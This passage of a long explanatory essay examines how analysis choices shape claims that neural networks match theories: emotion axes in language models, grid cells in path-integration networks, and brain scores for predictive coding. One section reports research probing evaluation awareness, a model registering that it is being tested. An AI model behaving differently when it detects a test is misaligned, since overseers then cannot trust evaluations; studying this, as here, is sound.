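The second and third components explain nearly the same amount of variance, so changing the words easily swaps their order. In his follow-up, Hollowell fitted the components to the 45 rated words alone in six Gemma 2 models. Arousal moved to the third component in all six, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. The models still had an arousal axis, but a researcher who checked only the second component would have missed it.

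Sofroniew and colleagues did not specify whether they fitted the components to all 171 emotions before comparing them with ratings, or only to the 45 rated ones. Hollowell used the 45 while developing his replication, then switched to all 171, which puts arousal on the second component. He had a good reason to switch, because the comparison then uses the same components as the rest of the study. He says he tuned none of these choices to Gemma's results, and he reports how much this one affects the result. Even so, it is one of the forking paths that Gelman and Loken described.

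He kept the original study's choice of tokens and its ten clusters, so his results don't show how much either one matters.

### Different stories

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the choice of stories by having two small models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. Each model then read both sets. The arousal correlation peaked at 0.17 in Apertus and 0.21 in Gemma when they read the stories by Apertus, and at 0.45 and 0.41 when they read the stories by Gemma.

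Both models did better with Gemma's stories, so the difference doesn't come from a model reading its own writing. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they have not checked. Nine stories per emotion is also far fewer than the 1,200 that Hollowell used, so the quirks of individual stories matter more.

Each of these figures is the highest value across 31 or 40 layers. When Apertus read Gemma's stories, its arousal correlation at a typical layer was closer to 0.3 than to 0.45.

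The choice of layer mattered even more for valence. When Gemma 4 read its own stories, the correlation between its first component and human valence ratings was 0.83 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 17. At layer 28, which matches the two-thirds depth used in the Claude study, it was 0.10. A team that kept to that depth would have reported that the valence axis failed to replicate, whereas van der Ben and colleagues reported a successful replication based on the 0.83. Their conclusion is defensible, because 0.83 is much too high to be a chance result. The overall arrangement of the emotions also changed little between those layers, which suggests that the model still represented valence, but no longer on the first component.

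Researchers can also use pictures instead of stories. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that process both images and text. They used seven sources, including AI-written stories, photographs of faces and synthetic scenes. The resulting tables of similarities between emotions had a median correlation of 0.95 when different models processed the same source, but only 0.66 when the same model processed different sources. One collection of photographs put disgust closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, than the other sources did.

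Xing and colleagues also found that the match with valence was fairly stable across sources and the match with arousal was not. That agrees with the results from stories, but six emotions are too few to say much about either axis. With six points, chance alone produces a correlation larger than 0.81 about one time in 20.

### Same model, different pipeline

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared 21 emotions across six model families. With the same extraction pipeline for every model, the similarity tables of five families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. The exception was the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, whose activations all pointed in nearly the same direction.

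Those vectors came from passages the models read. Jeong also extracted vectors from text the models generated, using two versions of the procedure that differed in eight settings. These included the number of prompts and samples, the layer, the token and the centering method. The two versions gave almost unrelated tables for the same model, with a correlation of 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B.

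These two figures don't show which settings matter, because all eight changed at once. One version used a single sample where the other used ten, so its results may have been mostly noise, which wouldn't match any other results. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the numerical precision at which the model ran in one version. Changing only the precision had a large effect, with the tables correlating at 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.

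Still, the contrast is a reason for caution about agreement between models. Five model families look alike when one researcher measures them all with the same passages and procedure, which could explain some of the similarity.

Comparing each result with human ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either. Two tables that are uncorrelated with each other can each correlate with a third at up to about 0.7. So two teams could, in principle, extract unrelated geometries from the same model and both report good agreement with the same human data. This case is extreme, but it shows why two methods that match the same theory may not have found the same structure.

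### What searching can and cannot produce

Suppose the human ratings have nothing to do with a model's components. Over 45 words, the correlation between them will still be larger than 0.29 in size about 5 percent of the time. Now suppose a researcher examines 14 layers, two components and three sets of ratings, which makes 84 correlations. If these are independent, the chance that none of them exceeds 0.29 is

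0.95⁸⁴ ≈ 0.013,

so she will find at least one with a probability of about 99 percent. Half the time, the largest of the 84 will be above 0.39.

The arousal correlation in Claude was 0.66, far outside this range. A chance correlation over 45 words is that large about once in 1.2 million attempts. She would find one in about 1 of every 15,000 searches of 84, and would need about 850,000 independent looks to have an even chance of finding one. The valence correlation of 0.81 is even further outside the range.

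Even these figures overstate what searching could produce by chance, because the 84 comparisons are not independent. Neighboring layers often contain nearly the same geometry, and different groups of raters mostly agree. The replication in Gemma 2 27B is also hard to attribute to searching. Hollowell took the words, the depth and the ratings from the original study, so he had few choices left to vary, and he still found strong correlations on both axes.

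Searching explains weak matches much better than strong ones. The correlation of 0.17 between arousal and the second component in Apertus was the best that van der Ben and colleagues reported for that model on its own stories. Chance correlations are smaller with their roughly 160 rated words than with 45, but the best of 31 independent layers would still reach 0.17 by chance more than half the time. The layers are not independent, so the true probability is lower, but 0.17 is still very little evidence of an arousal axis. The study's peaks of 0.41 and 0.45 are well beyond what such a search could produce by chance.

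A search can also exaggerate a real correlation. In Gemma 2 27B, a researcher free to choose the layer and combine two components could have reported 0.81 for arousal instead of 0.67. The correlation would not be due to chance, but it would make the arousal axis look clearer than it is.

### Choosing the theory and the standard

The calculation assumed that the researcher had already settled on looking for valence and arousal and on what would count as finding them, but she had to choose both.

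The choice of theory can produce matches in much the same way as the choice of layer. Tak and colleagues had ratings on 23 appraisals. If those scales were independent, a meaningless component measured over 45 words would correlate above 0.29 with at least one of them 69 percent of the time. A researcher can correct for testing 23 scales, but there is no obvious correction for a prediction as loose as "emotion is distributed across many neurons", because nobody has worked out how often a false theory would pass such a test.

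The standard for a match is just as flexible, as Hollowell's two studies show. In his replication, arousal in Gemma 2 27B failed because it was unstable. In the follow-up, he counted a model as having the "core emotion geometry" if its correlations with valence and arousal were both statistically significant and the arousal correlation was weaker. Gemma 2 27B passed with the same arousal correlation as before, 0.67, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B passed with a correlation of only 0.36.

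Hollowell states both standards openly, and they serve different purposes. The follow-up tested whether other models resembled Claude and Gemma 2 27B, in which arousal was the weaker axis. Oddly, a model with a better arousal axis than valence axis would have failed under this rule. Hollowell also says he set no numerical thresholds before the first study, so a reader can't tell what correlation would have been too low.

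Choices within the analysis can make the arousal axis appear, disappear or change its number. They affect the valence axis less, although in Gemma 4 an unlucky choice of layer can hide it.

Which theory language models appear to match depends more on the theory and standard researchers choose than on how they analyze the data. No plausible amount of searching through analyses would produce the strong correlations, so a stricter analysis would mostly leave them in place. But every rival theory accepts valence, so a researcher can credit Claude's valence axis to whichever theory she prefers, and correcting for multiple comparisons can't affect that choice.

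### Deciding in advance

Preregistration limits these freedoms by having researchers record their predictions and methods before they see the data. It also makes failed predictions harder to leave out of a paper. Hollowell preregistered his follow-up, and several of his predictions failed. He expected the first component to explain more of the variance in larger models, but in the base models its share fell from 31.6 percent at 2 billion parameters to 26.7 percent at 27 billion. He also expected instruction tuning to raise the arousal correlation, but the correlation fell slightly at all three model sizes.

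His most instructive result concerns whether larger models have a clearer arousal axis. The correlation rose from 0.50 in the 2B base model to 0.67 in the 27B. The registered test gave a p-value of 0.24, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But that test treated the two correlations as independent, although both used the same 45 words. So he also ran a bootstrap, which accounts for the overlap by recomputing the result on many random resamples of the words, and got a p-value of about 0.00001.

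Without a registration, he could have argued, correctly, that the bootstrap was the better test, and then announced a discovery. Instead, he kept the registered verdict and called the rise a lead. His own check on the choice of layer supports this caution. His rule was to read each model two-thirds of the way through, which for the 26 layers of the 2B model gave 17.33, rounded to 17. At layer 18, which he had registered as an alternative, the 2B model's arousal correlation was 0.66, and the rise from 2B to 27B shrank from 0.17 to 0.01.

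The bootstrap tested whether the rise depended on the words, but it could not test whether the rise depended on the layer, which was held fixed. Even a tiny p-value can't show whether a result depends on a choice that the test holds fixed.

Registration has limits too. Hollowell acknowledges that he settled some details of his tests only after he had extracted the vectors and had the measured values. Registering a rule also doesn't make it a good one. Rounding 17.33 to 17 was reasonable, but that choice determined whether there was anything to explain.

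### Running every version

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every reasonable version of the analysis and reports all the results. Hollowell did this on a small scale by repeating his rating-based tests with five combinations of ratings and words. The only registered verdict that changed was whether arousal leaves the second component when he fits the components to the rated words alone. Arousal stayed in the second component in none of the six models with the 1977 ratings, in five with 161 words from NRC-VAD, and in two with 126 words rated by Warriner and colleagues.

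A fuller example is evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to register that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations over prompts that announce a test and over prompts that resemble ordinary use, then take the difference between the two averages as a direction. They score how well this direction separates new examples of the two kinds. One published study found that the score rises with model size, and another found that it falls.

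In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending only on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Both published results fall within this range, so different prompts alone could explain why the two studies disagree.

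Correlations over four models are very unstable, and random scores would also produce both positive and negative ones. Noël therefore split the test items in half and found that each pair of prompts gave much the same trend on both halves (reliability 0.87). The trend is thus a stable effect of the prompts, but it may not hold for other models.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in the scores. In a further analysis, Noël varied details that published descriptions leave out, such as which layers to search and whether to shorten long prompts. The choice among twelve ways of filling in these details, all consistent with the published method, accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation, more than any other single factor.

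Noël also came close to measuring an artifact rate by randomly flipping the labels used to build the published directions. The resulting directions contain no information about evaluation, but their scores were still 70 to 116 percent of those of the published ones.

Because the 36 pairs were deliberately varied, they may exaggerate how much real studies would disagree. Noël replies that two real studies had already found trends in opposite directions. That is a fair answer about the trend's direction, but it doesn't show that results from typical prompts would vary as widely as these do.

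A multiverse analysis also includes only the versions its designer thinks of. If every version compares emotion vectors with valence and arousal, the match can hold in all of them without being evidence against appraisal theory.

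## Did neural networks confirm a theory of the brain's grid cells?

Researchers who study emotion in language models usually analyze models that others trained for another purpose. Neuroscientists who use neural networks as models of the brain often train their own, so they choose what each network has to learn. In research on neurons called grid cells, that choice largely determined whether the networks matched the brain.

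### A lattice in the brain

In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells, neurons in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. As a rat wanders around a room, each grid cell fires whenever the rat reaches one of many evenly spaced points, which form a triangular lattice. Researchers also call the pattern hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbors. Grid cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are offset from one another. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires at one or a few places in no regular pattern.

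The leading theory is that grid cells are a good solution to path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as a person does when crossing a dark room. Suppose a corridor has 35 positions. A code with one place cell per position needs 35 cells. Two modules of grid cells could represent the same positions with 12 cells, if the five cells in one module take turns so that each fires at every fifth position, and the seven cells in the other take turns so that each fires at every seventh. Each position then has a unique pair of active cells. A step to the right always moves the activity to the next cell in each module, so the same rule works everywhere in the corridor. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains the advantage of grid cells in much this way.

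In *On the optimality of grid cells*, Papadimitriou (2016) proved that when neurons are noisy, regularly repeating activity is the most sensitive to small movements along a line. But even if grids suit the task perfectly, a network might learn to solve it another way.

### Two networks that seemed to agree

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei trained networks that feed their activity back into themselves and so can keep a running total. Each network had 100 units and was trained to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became active at regularly spaced points in a grid-like pattern, others along walls or in bands. Neuroscientists had reported all three types in the entorhinal cortex. The wall units developed before the grid-like ones, and the corresponding cells develop in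 the same order in young rats. Cueva and Wei suggested that such cells may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently".

Cueva and Wei picked out the grid-like units by eye. In square arenas, the units' lattices were usually rectangular, whereas a rat's are triangular even in a square box. They acknowledged the mismatch and suggested that a rat raised only in a square environment might develop a square lattice. That suggestion is testable, but it also shows how easily researchers can turn a failed match into a prediction about rats.

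In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network at the AI company DeepMind to output the activity of simulated cells rather than coordinates. These were place cells and cells that respond to the direction an animal faces. Each place cell had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) response, strongest at its own location. The layer just before the output had 512 units, and the researchers silenced a random half of them at every training step, a technique called dropout.

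Banino and colleagues counted grid cells with a gridness score. To calculate it, a researcher maps where a unit is active and compares the map with shifted copies of itself, which produces a second map showing how the pattern repeats. The researcher then correlates the second map with rotated copies of itself. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees, but not after 30, 90 or 150, so the usual score is the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest of those at the other three angles. Banino and colleagues set the threshold at 0.37. After they shuffled each unit's patches of activity, only about 5 percent of the maps scored higher than that.

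By this standard, 129 of the 512 units resembled grid cells, compared with about 26 expected by chance. The average over 100 retrainings was 23 percent. The lattice spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimeters, each about one and a half times the last, a ratio within the range for rodents. The paper concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", and DeepMind's announcement said they had "spontaneously emerged". But the paper also reported that these representations did not appear without dropout or similar constraints, so "generic" is a questionable description of the network.

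### Where the lattice comes from

*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) offered a mathematical explanation. Their fullest account, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), also reports a problem with the DeepMind result. The units in DeepMind's network had grid scores no higher than those of smoothed random noise. Banino and colleagues had shown that the units' maps were more regular than shuffled maps, but smooth random maps are also more regular than shuffled ones.

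Sorscher and colleagues got much more regular hexagonal grids by preventing the units from having negative activity and giving each target place cell an inhibitory surround, a ring around its preferred location where its activity falls below zero. A difference of Gaussians, a narrow bump minus a wider one, has this shape.

Their theory treats the problem as something close to PCA. A unit is most useful if its activity across the room helps to reconstruct the activity of all the target cells, so the best pattern is the targets' first principal component. As with gene frequencies in villages along a road, the components are waves. The order of the waves depends on how the similarity in target activity between two places changes with the distance between them.

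Consider a circular track with 12 positions. With plain bumps, suppose the similarity is 1 at the same position, 0.6 one step away, 0.2 two steps away and 0 beyond that. With a surround, suppose it is 1, 0.5, −0.2, −0.4, −0.2 and then 0. If s(d) is the similarity at d steps, the strength of a wave with m cycles around the track is

Σ s(d) · cos(2πmd/12), summed over all 12 positions.

| Cycles around the track | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
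|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bumps | 2.60 | 2.24 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Bumps with a surround | 0.40 | 1.87 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The strongest pattern is flat when the bumps are plain, but it repeats twice around the track when they have a surround. The calculation doesn't use the animal's movement.

In a room, waves of the favored length can run in any direction and combine into different patterns. Two waves at right angles, each ranging from −1 to 1, add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another can add up to a triangular lattice that ranges from −1.5 to 3. The triangular lattice goes less far below zero, so it better suits units that cannot have negative activity.

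If this explanation is right, grids should form even in a network that doesn't track anything. Sorscher and colleagues tested this with a simple feedforward network that received place-cell activity but no information about movement. With a surround and no negative values, it also formed hexagonal grids.

This control experiment matters more than any of the matches, because if the same targets produce grids with or without the task, grids are no evidence that the task produces them. In the earlier calculation, this means the artifact rate is high. According to the paper's discussion, grid cells alone do not imply path integration. But its list of highlights says that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells" and leaves out the surround.

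### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often networks trained on path integration form grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the training method, the target and many smaller settings. A network counted as having learned the task if its average position error was under 10 centimeters in an arena 2.2 meters wide. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks learned the task, but few had even one such unit.

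The lenient rule favored finding grids, and so did the researchers' choice to concentrate on settings close to those that had worked before. Even so, the proportion "few out of 11,000" depends on which settings they tried, so it doesn't estimate anything in nature.

The comparison between targets is more informative. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or plain Gaussian place cells learned to track position but did not form grids. Differences of Gaussians rarely produced grids. Only a "difference of softmaxes" produced them often. This target rescales each bump so that the activity of all the place cells adds up to 1, then subtracts the wide bump from the narrow one.

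This detail was essential. Earlier papers by Sorscher's group had described differences of Gaussians with equal heights, but the group's code used differences of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the targets the papers described, no grids appeared. They then searched the range of heights in which the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs did better than the softmax networks, and two runs with the same settings but different random starting points did poorly.

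Networks trained on more realistic targets, in which each place cell had several fields of different sizes, tracked position just as accurately but formed no grids. In the networks that did form grids, the width of the place fields in the targets set the grid spacing, and the grid cells almost always formed a single module, whereas a rodent has several. A researcher could therefore get a realistic spacing by choosing the right width, but couldn't claim to have predicted it.

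### The reply and what each side concedes

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. They treated the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for the new results, according to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The theory accounts for only some of them. It implies that most networks using differences of Gaussians should fail, as they did, but it also implies that networks using those in the right range should succeed, and most of these failed too.

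The two groups also disagreed about particular experiments. Sorscher's group released code in which plain Gaussian targets produced lattices, though square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and a particular training algorithm. Without dropout the lattices disappeared, but the network tracked position just as well. Sorscher's group also replied that grids were robust to the width of the softmax targets, and showed results for widths of 11 to 13 centimeters. Schaeffer and colleagues had tested widths of 8 to 20 centimeters, and when they used networks as large as those in the reply, grids again disappeared within that range. Both results can be accurate, because grids could persist across the narrower range and still disappear elsewhere in the wider one.

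The critics acknowledge that they reproduced the hexagonal grids with softmax targets, and they see no harm in designing a network to produce grids if researchers say so openly. They also say that they do not object to tuning itself, which all deep learning requires. Sorscher and colleagues say that the surround is essential and that they use place-cell targets to explore possible networks, without claiming that real grid cells develop this way.

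Researchers still disagree about whether the surround is a reasonable assumption. Sorscher and colleagues call it a simple biological constraint. The critics reply that real place cells have no such surround. Dorrell and Whittington agree that plain Gaussians fit recorded place cells better, and they consider this mismatch a much more serious problem than fine-tuning, because the brain could use the finely tuned values.

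The critics' charge that researchers "bake in" the grids is slightly too strong. No single target cell has a repeating pattern, so the targets supply a preferred spacing but not a triangular lattice. In the theory, the triangular lattice comes from the ban on negative activity. The simulations support this less clearly, because the critics found that the ban raised scores for square lattices more than for triangular ones.

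Experiments have overturned the claim that training on path integration is enough to produce grid cells. Thousands of networks learned the task without forming them, and one network formed them without ever performing the task. Some networks trained on path integration do develop grid cells. Researchers had built part of the expected result into the training target, which they could easily miss because they had described the target as a model of place cells. If they also kept adjusting a network until it formed grids, they can't count the grids as a discovery.

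### What the task contributes

The networks may still provide some support for a narrower theory. Dorrell and Whittington point out that without path integration, the models with inhibitory surrounds produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, while real modules have only one. When a network also has to track position, its lattices line up. This shared orientation lets one rule update a whole module, as in the corridor example, so it makes sense that the task would produce it.

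Newer networks form grids without being trained to match simulated place cells. Schaeffer and other colleagues reported in 2023 that they obtained several grid modules by combining path integration with requirements on the code itself. For example, different positions must have clearly different activity patterns, and for nearby positions, the distance between patterns must correspond to the distance in the room. These requirements are easier to justify than giving simulated place cells a surround that real ones lack. But the designers knew what grid cells looked like before they chose the requirements, so a milder version of the critics' objection applies to their own model.

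A network whose units closely resemble grid cells may still work differently from a brain. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units from their network, it became much worse at tracking position. Dorrell and Whittington describe other trained networks in which band-like units track position and the grid units aren't needed. No trained network has reproduced the mechanism that recordings from rodents support, in which cells sensitive to both position and direction shift activity from one grid cell to the next.

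Comparing the networks with recorded neurons doesn't settle the matter either. Sorscher and colleagues found that their network's units could predict the activity of rat entorhinal neurons almost as well as neurons from another rat could. But random maps with the same average activity and correlations between places predicted it about as well. So did the DeepMind network, whose supposed grid cells were no more grid-like than noise.

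The better evidence that grid cells serve path integration comes from animals. In one experiment, researchers removed a type of receptor from the entorhinal cortex and nearby regions in mice. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioral evidence "specific and strong". Sorscher and colleagues cite the same experiment but are more cautious, because it is hard to disturb grid cells without disturbing anything else.

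## Did language models confirm that the brain works by prediction?

Unlike the grid-cell researchers, neuroscientists who study language rarely train their own networks. They usually test how well the activations of existing language models predict brain recordings from people reading or listening. Language models learn by predicting the next word. According to a popular theory, called predictive coding or predictive processing, the brain also constantly guesses what will come next and corrects itself when it guesses wrong. When language models turned out to predict brain recordings unusually well, some researchers took this as support for the theory.

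### From activations to a brain score

Suppose people read several hundred sentences in a brain scanner. A researcher gives a language model the same sentences and records its activations at one layer. For each voxel, she fits a linear regression on some of the sentences to predict the voxel's response from the activations. She then uses the regression to predict responses to the sentences she left out, and correlates the predictions with the measured responses.

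Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest correlation possible given the noise, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's correlation by it. A correlation of 0.16 with a ceiling of 0.32 gives 50 percent. The model's brain score is the average of these percentages over voxels and people.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) calculated brain scores for 43 models on three datasets. For the Pereira dataset, ten people read short passages during fMRI. For the Fedorenko dataset, five people read 52 sentences, one word at a time, while electrodes on or in the brain recorded its activity. For the Blank dataset, five people listened to eight stories during fMRI.

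GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, did best overall. It scored close to 100 percent of the ceiling on Pereira and Fedorenko and 32 percent on Blank. But the ceilings were low, with correlations of about 0.32 for Pereira, 0.17 for Fedorenko and 0.20 for Blank. Even a perfect score on Pereira accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

Most importantly for the theory, models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the datasets. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms in the brain".

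### Neighbors on both sides of the split

A brain score is meaningful only if the test sentences are not closely related to the sentences used to fit the regression. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so three sentences of a passage could be in the training set and the fourth in the test set.

Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a voxel's signal is 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1 during the four sentences of one passage, and −0.9, −1.1, −1.0 and −0.8 during the next. If the last sentence of each passage is in the test set, averaging the other three values predicts 1.0 and −1.0, close to the measured 1.1 and −0.8. This prediction requires knowing only which passage each sentence came from. Holding out whole passages prevents this form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the training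 data.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) measured the leak with a deliberately trivial baseline. The baseline ignored the words and gave sentences similar lists of numbers if they were near each other in a passage, and unrelated lists if they came from different passages. With random splits, it predicted the Pereira recordings better than GPT2-XL did. On Blank, it explained about 104 times as much variance as GPT2-XL.

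The leak also changed which parts of the model seemed most like the brain. On Pereira, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with random splits, but the middle layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in one of the dataset's two experiments and −0.76 in the other.

The same team extended the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025 under another title. They tested 36 of the original 43 models with whole passages, sentences or stories held out. Next-word prediction still correlated with brain scores on all three datasets when they included two static models, which give a word the same numbers in every context. These two did badly on both measures, which was enough to create a correlation. Among the other 34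 models, the correlation was not significant on any dataset when the researchers used each model's best method of extracting activations.

That doesn't rule out a relation. With 34 models, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about half the time. But most of the evidence that Schrimpf and colleagues offered for the relation hasn't held up. Neither has their finding that next-word predictors match the brain better than models trained to fill in missing words.

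### What simple features explain

Holding out whole passages reduced GPT2-XL's scores, but they stayed above zero on the Pereira and Fedorenko datasets. The team then asked how much of the remaining scores required a language model. For example, if GPT2-XL explains 4 percent of the variance in the recordings, a simple baseline explains 3.5 percent, and the two together explain 4.3 percent, then GPT2-XL adds 0.8 percentage points to the baseline. That is 20 percent of what GPT2-XL explains alone, so the baseline accounts for the other 80 percent.

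| Dataset | GPT2-XL's original brain score | Share explained by the trivial baseline, random splits | Share explained by simple features, proper splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Close to 100% | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Fedorenko | Close to 100% | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| Blank | 32% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The last two columns come from Hadidi and colleagues. Their simple features were position (in the passage, sentence or story) and the number of words, plus static word embeddings for Pereira. The figure for Blank is not very informative, because GPT2-XL explained almost none of the variance in that data. In the earlier study, Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL predicted Blank no better than chance.

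Feghhi and colleagues also added features one at a time for the two experiments in the Pereira dataset. Sentence length and position accounted for 39 and 61 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. Adding static word embeddings raised these figures to 81 and 90 percent. Adding information about word senses and sentence structure, which depends on context, raised them to 90 and 98 percent.

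The same approach explained why GPT2-XL had scored about 51 percent in Schrimpf and colleagues' tests before any training, when its weights were still random. Schrimpf and colleagues had suggested that the model's architecture might already resemble the brain's. But an untrained network also gives a good estimate of the artifact rate, and 51 percent would be worryingly high. Feghhi and colleagues traced the success on Pereira to sentence length and position. They added up the activations over each sentence's tokens, so longer sentences produced larger totals, and the model's input marks each token's position even before training. These two features accounted for 98 percent of the untrained model's success in one experiment and all of it in the other.

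Brain activity that a simple baseline accounts for may still be related to language. In the Fedorenko dataset, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted the rise as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A baseline that uses only a word's position would also predict that rise. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate position from the linguistic content that goes with it. Their results show that we can't tell from these datasets what, if anything, GPT2-XL has in common with the brain.

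Context also retained some advantage. On the Pereira dataset, GPT2-XL still predicted the recordings significantly better than the simple features did under two of the three methods of extracting its activations. But adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved predictions in only about 3.4 percent of voxels.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) covered three languages and found a similarly mixed result. A late layer of a multilingual BERT predicted brain activity better than the model's own input embeddings, so context contributed something. But FastText, a separately trained set of static word embeddings, did at least as well as BERT overall. Whether context seems to help can therefore depend on how good the static embeddings are.

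### The reply from larger datasets

The fullest reply appeared in *Open reviews* (2025), a neuroscientist's public review of the 2025 version. The reviewer called the criticism of random splits "unequivocally correct" but warned against applying it to the whole field, because many groups had always held out continuous stretches of data and many had also controlled for word rate. The reviewer also thought the three datasets were odd, with few participants and mostly simple materials. Larger studies, the reviewer noted, had found the correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit. One by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King used fMRI from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95.

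Hadidi and colleagues largely agree. In the published version, they limit their conclusions to the three datasets and report that, of the 28 studies they reviewed on other datasets, only one used random splits. They describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. Researchers using the Pereira dataset also seem to be moving away from random splits. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), for example, keeps all the sentences of a passage on the same side of the split.

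*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion. It required models to pass several tests at once, including comparisons with scrambled and random features, and none of the 146 combined results passed. But the tests may be too strict for some of the data. In one of the three main datasets, recordings from one person failed to match those from another on a similar test, so a language model's failure there is not very informative.

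### German translation predicts the brain too

One of the larger studies the reviewer cited for the correlation was by two researchers who doubt that the correlation supports predictive coding. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, used fMRI from five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories, and tested their predictions on a story not in the training data. They compared 97 sets of activations and embeddings from language models, translation models, grammatical taggers and static word embeddings. The better a set predicted the next word, the better it predicted brain activity, with a correlation of 0.847.

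They then measured how useful each set was in general by testing how well a compressed version could reconstruct the other 96. This correlated with brain fit at 0.864, which did not differ significantly from 0.847. Finally, they measured how well each set could reconstruct the activations of an English-to-German translation model. That correlated with brain fit at 0.780, although none of the five listeners spoke fluent German.

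A model's success at predicting brain activity doesn't show that the brain performs the task the model was trained on, such as translating English into German. Antonello and Huth suggest that activations predict brain activity well when they contain many kinds of linguistic information, and that learning to predict words is one good way to acquire it. Schrimpf and colleagues had tried to rule out rival explanations by testing other language tasks, but performance on a particular task doesn't measure whether a model contains information useful for many tasks.

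The correlation in the original three datasets failed as evidence because slow drift, sentence length and similar features could produce much of it. Researchers can fix that with better splits and baselines. The correlation that Antonello and Huth found survives proper testing, but it is equally likely under a rival theory. More participants and cleaner recordings would therefore measure it more precisely but wouldn't make it stronger evidence that the brain works by prediction.

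*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) provides some evidence for the rival account. In the study, researchers altered models so that they matched brain recordings less well, while trying to preserve their ability to model language. The altered models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models. If their next-word prediction stayed intact, then how well a model matches brain recordings depends on linguistic information that prediction scores don't fully capture.

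Antonello and Huth also looked for a result that would distinguish the theories. GPT-2's last layers are the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, those layers should explain some brain activity that earlier layers don't. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the ninth of the 12 layers fit brain activity best, and the last layer explained no additional activity in any part of the cortex.

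This counts against the idea that the brain stores predictions in a form like GPT-2's output, but not against the looser idea that the brain learns by predicting and ends up with generally useful features, as language models do. Antonello and Huth find the looser idea plausible but too vague to test, and they say none of their results is evidence against predictive coding.

### Activity before the word

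A more direct test is to look for signs of a word in brain activity before the person hears it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, used the embedding of each word in a story to predict activity at electrodes in listeners' brains. The predictions were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. They were also better for words that were easy to guess, as we would expect if listeners had already thought of them. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, reported that brain activity in 304 listeners was easier to predict when the analysis included information about later words.

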